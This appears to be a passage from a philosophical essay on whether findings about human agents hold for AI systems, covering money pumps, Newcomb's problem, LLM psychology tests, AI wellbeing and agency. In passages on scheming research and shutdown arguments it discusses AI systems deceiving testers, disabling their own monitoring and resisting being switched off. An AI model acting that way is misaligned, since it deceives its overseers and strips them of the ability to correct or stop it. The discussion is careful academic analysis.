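Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem based on this trick. If an agent does almost as well as possible under a wide range of such interventions, and we know its goal, then in nearly all cases we can recover an approximate causal model of its surroundings from its choices. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which intervention is in force and that its choice doesn't alter the conditions that determine its score. It doesn't establish whether any state inside the agent represents the model.

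To apply the test, we would have to look for such a state. Suppose we find activations in a trained program that encode the ratio 1.5, and when we change them to encode 3, the program starts switching at 0.25 instead of 0.4. An agent with the new estimate should switch at 0.25, so the estimate would pass the test for a belief even though nobody explicitly coded it. To find a preference, we would have to find a state that ranks the outcomes and check that changing it redirects the program's choices without altering its estimates. We couldn't identify a preference from choices alone, because we can't use them to separate an agent's goals from its mistakes.

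A state can meet all three conditions without our knowing what it represents. If we disconnect the table program from the forecast and the umbrella stand, and connect it to an estimate of burglary risk and the lock on a safe, it will run exactly as before, with the same numbers. But the 0 that represented getting soaked will now represent losing the silver in the safe.

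## When a conclusion about one kind of agent holds for another

Calling two things agents isn't enough to show that a conclusion about one holds for the other, because a loose enough definition of "agent" includes even a planet. For example, if people whose preferences go round in a circle lose money, it doesn't follow that a machine with circular preferences will lose money too. Researchers make similar inferences about how machines should choose, what psychological tests measure and which things deserve moral concern, and some of their conclusions may be right.

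### The inference and its repair

The faulty inference has this form:

1. Agents of one kind, usually people, have a certain feature.
2. We also call this other thing an agent.
3. So it has the feature.

If "agent" changes meaning between the first two steps, the argument fails. It can also fail when the meaning stays the same. Platypuses are mammals in the same sense as dogs, but they lay eggs instead of giving birth to live young.

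Saturn counts as an agent if maximising some utility function is enough, but conclusions about people don't hold for Saturn just because both meet that definition. We can sometimes talk people out of a bad plan, and we blame people who get what they want at others' expense. We can't talk Saturn out of its orbit, and it makes no sense to blame it for pulling comets off course. People with large ambitions also tend to gather resources, and Saturn does gain a little mass from the dust and meteoroids that fall into it. However, gravity explains this, and the claim that Saturn wants to follow its path doesn't help us predict how much will fall in.

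To tell whether a conclusion about one kind of agent holds for another, we have to find out why the first kind has the feature in question. People drown if they stay underwater for ten minutes, because they need air from the surface. A trout can stay under all its life because it doesn't need that air. A sperm whale needs it but can hold its breath for more than an hour. So we have to check whether the new case has the property the original argument depends on, and whether other differences, like the whale's ability to hold its breath, might change the result. We can then decide whether the conclusion holds without having to decide whether to call the whale a mammal.

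### Pumping money out of people and machines

A man who trades his apple for an orange, the orange for a pear, and the pear for an apple, paying a penny each time, is the victim of a money pump. Each round costs him threepence and leaves him with an apple again. If he begins with an apple and a pound, he will have an apple and a penny after 33 rounds. The person he trades with doesn't need to deceive him, because at every step he prefers what he gets to what he gives up.

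The argument requires more than that he is an agent. He must own something he would rather not lose, and someone must offer him the trades. He must take each offer by itself, without looking ahead or noticing that he has made the same trades before. He must also care only about fruit and money, because if he enjoyed trading in circles, he would be getting that enjoyment for his money.

Some writers have used such arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out their reasoning in *There are no coherence theorems*. It goes roughly like this:

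1. There are theorems showing that unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Thornley denies the first premise. Circular preferences do cause trouble, but an agent's preferences can also have gaps, which violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom. Suppose the director of a charity has no view on whether it is better to teach people to read or to help people live to sixty. She has a grant that will teach 101 people to read. Someone offers to swap it for a grant that will help 100 people live to sixty, then to swap that for a grant that will teach 100 people to read. She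 has no objection to either swap, but after both, her grant will teach one fewer person to read and she has gained nothing in return.

She can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, which doesn't require her to decide how many new readers are worth one long life. For example, if she has given up a grant that would teach 101 people to read, she refuses one that would teach 100.

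She can avoid the pump without ranking all the outcomes on one scale, which the argument was supposed to show she must do. We can always invent utilities that her choices maximise, but this doesn't show that her rule is really a utility function, since we can do the same for Saturn. Whether an agent can avoid the pump without such a ranking matters for designing machines, because Thornley hopes that engineers can use gaps in a machine's preferences to stop it resisting being switched off.

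The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that even if we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it doesn't follow that the agent pursues goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, also accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

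Defenders of the inference accept that a machine could prefer trading in circles, but they doubt that training would produce one. If engineers reward a machine for outcomes, a version that wastes money on circular trades will score worse than one that doesn't, so training will tend to remove the habit. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion of this sort, that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour but no guarantee of it.

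This argument seems better than the one from the theorems, but it relies on a different property, which is having been trained or selected for results. A chess program has this property, and so does a language model to the extent that its developers rewarded it for finishing tasks, but Saturn doesn't. The strength of the pressure also matters. If a language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in a questionnaire, it loses nothing, because nobody has offered it a trade and it owns nothing to trade with. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer such cycles in larger models, as the defenders would expect, but that alone doesn't show that exploitation or wasted effort removed them.

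The philosopher Adam Bales argues that three claims are false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. According to a summary by Harris, we could predict how AI will behave if all three were true.

Each of these claims could fail. A shop that never has thieves may be right not to pay for a guard. Similarly, a machine that is rarely exposed to anyone who would exploit it may keep some odd preferences because it would lose more by correcting them than by keeping them. The charity director's rule is a counterexample to the second claim. The third could fail because, even if we know that a machine maximises expected utility, we can't predict whether it will build hospitals or casinos unless we also know its utilities.

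The critics are right that the theorems alone can't justify a prediction about machines. The defenders may still be right about many of the machines people build, but they need evidence about training to support this, and money pumps don't provide it.

### Newcomb's problem and the engineer

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. You can take a closed box, or both that box and an open one that contains $1,000. Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast your choice. If she expected you to take only the closed box, she put $1,000,000 in it. If she expected you to take both, she left it empty.

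| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, people who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. This difference seems like a good reason to take one box. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice causes, you should take both, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in each column of the table you get $1,000 more by taking both.

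Suppose an engineer is building a robot to play this game for her, and the predictor will read the robot's program before filling the box. Everyone can agree that the engineer should build a robot that takes one box. We might then infer that a person should take one box too, since the robot and the person are both agents facing the same choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this inference when they defend functional decision theory, under which you should take one box if the predictor forecast your choice by running your algorithm. In a passage that *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* quotes, they point out that we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed their theory, because its followers get more of what they want. They find it strange to suppose that the correct theory of rationality is one we would want to hide from her.

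The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper defending functional decision theory, and explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose a blackmailer has learned something that would ruin you, and wants one dollar to keep quiet. She is very good at predicting who will pay, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. An engineer who is still designing a robot can build one that blackmailers will expect to refuse, which makes it less likely to be blackmailed.

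Even a designer might not choose functional decision theory for the agent she builds. Schwarz points out that she should avoid it if someone were going to punish robots that followed it. He also imagines a man who knows that having children will make him miserable, and who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so under the theory he should have children. Someone designing only this man would have no reason to make him choose this way, since his program can't affect whether he was born.

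Schwarz would instead change what the robot cares about. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each twin gets five years in prison if both confess, and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish twin who follows causal decision theory confesses. But if she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, she will consider the total number of years they both serve.

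| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 | 10 |
| She confesses | 10 | 10 |

Staying silent is now never worse and may be much better. A robot with such feelings would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks situations like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours. This may be truer of people than of programs, because a company about to deal with someone else's program might be able to run a copy of it first and see what it does, which nobody can do with a person.

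MacAskill's counterexample to the theory is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take, while the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she forecast that you would take the right-hand box. She would have put no bomb there if she had forecast that you would take the left-hand one. Her forecasts are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and nobody will ever predict your actions again. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box.

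The odds before the forecast show how the theory leads here. Someone disposed to take the right-hand box is almost certain to lose $100, while someone disposed to take the left has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of dying and otherwise loses nothing. Taking the right is the better disposition only if avoiding such a death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars, about a trillion times the world's annual output. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, a defender of this approach argues that we should judge policies by these original odds, and that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how people come to be in it.

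MacAskill thinks that this changes the subject from acts to decision procedures. The standard for a right act may differ from the best rule to follow. In chess, for example, whoever gives checkmate wins, but a beginner is helped more by rules such as not bringing the queen out too early than by being told to give checkmate. In a prisoner's dilemma, which is like the twins' dilemma except that the other player needn't be your twin, MacAskill says that defecting can be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. He also doubts that functional decision theory is the best rule. He expects the best decision procedure to code into an AI to be much messier than any of the standard theories, and to depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power.

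Another commenter suggests that a version of the bomb case works as an objection to applying such theories to people, but not to AIs. One possible reason is that people and AIs can care about different things. The predictor may have simulated the agent to make her forecast, so the agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation. An engineer could build a program that cares about what happens to the original, whether or not the program is a simulation. But a person usually cares about herself in particular. If she is the simulation, she may have nothing to lose either way, and if she isn't, taking the left-hand box will burn her. She should therefore take the right-hand box.

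When the argument resumed in 2026, critics of functional decision theory again said that decision theory is about which choices are wise, not about which dispositions are beneficial to have or how to program an AI. Defenders complained that the critics were winning the argument by definition. One proposed compromise is to give the study of commitments its own name. On this view, someone who takes the box with the bomb honors a commitment she would have made beforehand, and we needn't call her choice rational.

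The engineer's argument depends on her choosing before the predictor acts. A person can sometimes be in the same position. If you know that the predictor will study you tomorrow, you can sign a contract today to pay a friend $2,000 if you take both boxes. You will then have no reason to take both, and the predictor will see this and fill the closed box. Even a causal decision theorist should sign. But once the predictor has filled the closed box or left it empty, you can no longer do what the engineer did. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right that you should take one box, but they would need to show that we ought to judge choices by the policies behind them, and the robot's success doesn't show this.

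### Giving people's tests to machines

Psychologists use stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate to test whether children understand that people can have false beliefs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave 40 such tasks to eleven language models. Each task had a story in which someone had a false belief, three similar stories in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight stories right, so a model guessing between two answers for each story would pass about one task in 256.

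| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Older models | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, early 2023 | 20% |
| GPT-4, mid-2023 | 75% |

Six-year-olds do about as well as GPT-4 did. These models are old now, but the difficulty of interpreting their scores isn't confined to them.

The stories about true beliefs are needed because a model can answer correctly about false beliefs for the wrong reason. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman used a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone who couldn't see inside would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same answer, even though the person could now see the popcorn. It seems to have recognised the kind of story without working out what the person could see.

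A child who passes the original test has probably not read hundreds of stories about moved chocolate, so it is hard to see how she could pass without some grasp of false belief. A language model may have read that many, so a pass would be less informative. Kosinski's controls rule out the simplest shortcuts, so GPT-4's score is much better evidence than a pass on the Maxi story would be. We could also test whether the model uses what people believe in tasks that don't resemble the stories, such as deciding which of several colleagues needs to hear that a meeting has moved.

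Personality questionnaires raise a similar problem. Tom Sühr and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that language models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Their answers also didn't fall into the five separate traits that psychologists find in people.

Suppose people rate each statement from 1 to 5, and we score the second one backwards by subtracting the answer from 6. Someone who answers 3 to both statements gets an average score of 3, and is presumably neither very outgoing nor very shy. A model that answers 5 to both gets scores of 5 and 1, which also average 3, but we have learned only that it tends to agree.

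Greg Serapio-García and colleagues reported more favourable results in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). For larger models trained to follow instructions, and with certain prompts, the scores were reliable and agreed with scores from other questionnaires. Prompts could also change a model's apparent personality, and the change showed in the social media posts it wrote. So a questionnaire can validly predict the style of a model's writing. But we take a person's score to describe something that stays much the same from one conversation to the next, and a trait that changes with the prompt is more like a role an actor plays.

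In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticize research into whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly and strategically pursue goals their designers didn't intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. They argue that the ape researchers credited apes with human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for.

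A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed separately for the water and the bird she saw. Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, could make sentences. When he studied the recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

Like Washoe's signing at the lake, a single case of an AI system deceiving its testers can be interpreted in more than one way. To find out what the behaviour means, researchers can vary the conditions and see, for example, whether the system still deceives them when the prompt doesn't tell it to reach its goal at any cost. Summerfield and colleagues want more careful research, and don't claim that AI is safe. A system that disables its own monitoring could do serious harm even if nothing in it resembles a human plot. People who worry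 about this can often describe what the system does, and the conditions under which it does it again, without using the word "scheming".

### Preferences without experience

We usually have some reason to help people get what they want. The umbrella program has preferences in the sense of the last section when it stores utilities that control its choices. If having preferences were enough to give us a reason to help, we would also have some reason to help the program get what it prefers. Hardly anyone thinks we owe anything to a device that unlocks umbrellas, so either its preferences are too simple to give us a reason to help, or our reason to help people comes from something other than their preferences.

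Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI systems may have interests. They mean language agents, which use a language model to store memories, make plans and act on them. They think these agents plausibly have beliefs and desires. On several leading theories of well-being, they argue, this could be enough for the agents' lives to go well or badly, even if the agents aren't conscious. According to desire theories, for instance, your life goes better when you get what you want.

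Human cases give desire theories some support. Suppose a woman's friends despise her and laugh at her behind her back, but she never finds out and is as happy as if they loved her. Many people think this makes her life worse, although her experiences are the same. If something can be bad for her without affecting her experiences, then perhaps something can also be bad for an entity that has no experiences.

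But the woman has experiences, and she would be hurt if she found out. This difference may prevent us from applying the same conclusion to a being without consciousness. Our judgement about her shows that something can be bad for a conscious being without entering its consciousness, but it doesn't settle whether anything can be bad for a being that has no consciousness.

Peter Singer holds that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests at all. A stone that a schoolboy kicks along a road, he says, has no interest in being left alone, whereas a mouse would, because it would suffer. He is surely right about the stone, but it has no desires either, so we can't tell from the example whether it would need desires or the ability to suffer or enjoy things in order to have interests.

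In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers imagines Vulcans, who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, Singer's condition is too strict. But Vulcans are still conscious, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is needed for moral status. To decide between his view and that of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, we would have to consider a being with complex desires but no consciousness. People disagree about what we would owe it, and it is hard to be sure we are imagining such a being rather than a conscious person who is merely quiet.

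Even for people, satisfying a desire may not be enough to make life go better. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has a serious illness. You want her to recover, and then you forget her. Years later she does recover, but you never hear about it. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes your life go better. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only desires about your own life. If we apply the same limit to machines, a program that "wants" its user to stay dry may have nothing at stake, because its preference is about someone else.

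To infer a machine's interests from its preferences, we need a moral premise about whether desires can matter without experience. We also need to show that the machine's preferences are the kind a good desire theory would count. Better evidence about how the machine works could help with the second requirement but not the first. Someone who accepts that desires can matter without experience, and doesn't limit which ones count, may end up closer than they would like to Oesterheld's sum, in which even a block of four cells may have preferences to be weighed.

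### Whether agency is a natural kind

The repair would often be unnecessary if agency were a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature whether or not we find it useful to group them. Gold is a standard example. Once chemists have measured the melting point of one pure sample, they can rely on the figure for every other. Jade is different because jewellers use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we can't assume that a density measured on one piece of jade will hold for the next.

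In 2026 sceptics argued that agency isn't a natural kind. They think that when we ask whether something is an agent, we really want to know how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" sums up the answer well enough when we talk about people, but may mislead us about machines. They worry in particular that people take utility maximisation to be what a real agent would do, and so assume that a messy AI system will turn into a utility maximiser as it improves.

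Their opponents replied that this sets the standard too high. If a concept counts as a natural kind because it is useful in science, then agency is as natural as many other concepts in biology, where it helps to explain creatures that sense things and move about. They added that utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rationality, and that we can explain what an agent is without it. Both sides seem partly right, because agency is useful in biology, but that doesn't guarantee that what we learn about animals will hold for programs.

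*We are confused about agency* compares agency with life, which seems more apt than a comparison with gold. Living things evolved, carry genetic information and can't break the laws of thermodynamics, but they do similar things by very different mechanisms. By this analogy, agents should also work by different mechanisms while solving common problems in similar ways and facing some of the same limits.

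If that is right, only some conclusions about agents will carry over from one kind to another. A conclusion about life that depends only on thermodynamics holds for both a person and a bacterium. But oxygen, which keeps people alive, kills the bacteria that Dretske wrote about. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models may carry over, because it applies to anything that does well enough under a wide range of interventions, whatever it is made of. They stated the property the theorem requires, so readers can use the result without first settling what an agent is.

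A critic of the essay thinks expected utility theory has known faults and that a better theory will replace it, as Einstein's theory replaced older ideas of space and time. The reply is that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but there may be no single tidy theory for real ones, which have limited time and memory. Another commenter argues that any theory of limited agents should agree with the ideal theory when we remove the limits. That is a fair requirement, but it doesn't show that such a theory exists. If someone finds one, we will still have to check whether a given machine meets its conditions.

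We can also consider the parts of an agent separately. An agent needs goals, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of carrying out its plans. A healthy adult has all four, but some can exist without the others.

| | Goals | Awareness | Planning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult running an errand | Adult | Adult | Adult | Adult |
| Doctor treating a patient in a coma | Patient's earlier wishes | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
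| Driver following a satnav | Driver | Mostly satnav | Satnav | Driver |

The argument that an advanced AI would resist being switched off doesn't carry over to a satnav. The argument usually assumes that the AI has a goal, knows that it can't reach the goal once it is off, can work out how to prevent this and can act on its plan. A satnav knows where the car is and plans routes better than most drivers, but the destination is the driver's goal, and nothing in the satnav will try to stop her from switching it off halfway there.

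The parts may be hard to keep separate in more capable systems. A program trained to plan well for any purpose may pick up purposes of its own, much as a human adviser may steer clients towards what suits him. People can also combine parts that are harmless alone. If a company connects a planner without goals to a program that stores the company's sales target and can send emails and spend money, the combination has all four parts. The answer we gave for the satnav may not hold for this combination.
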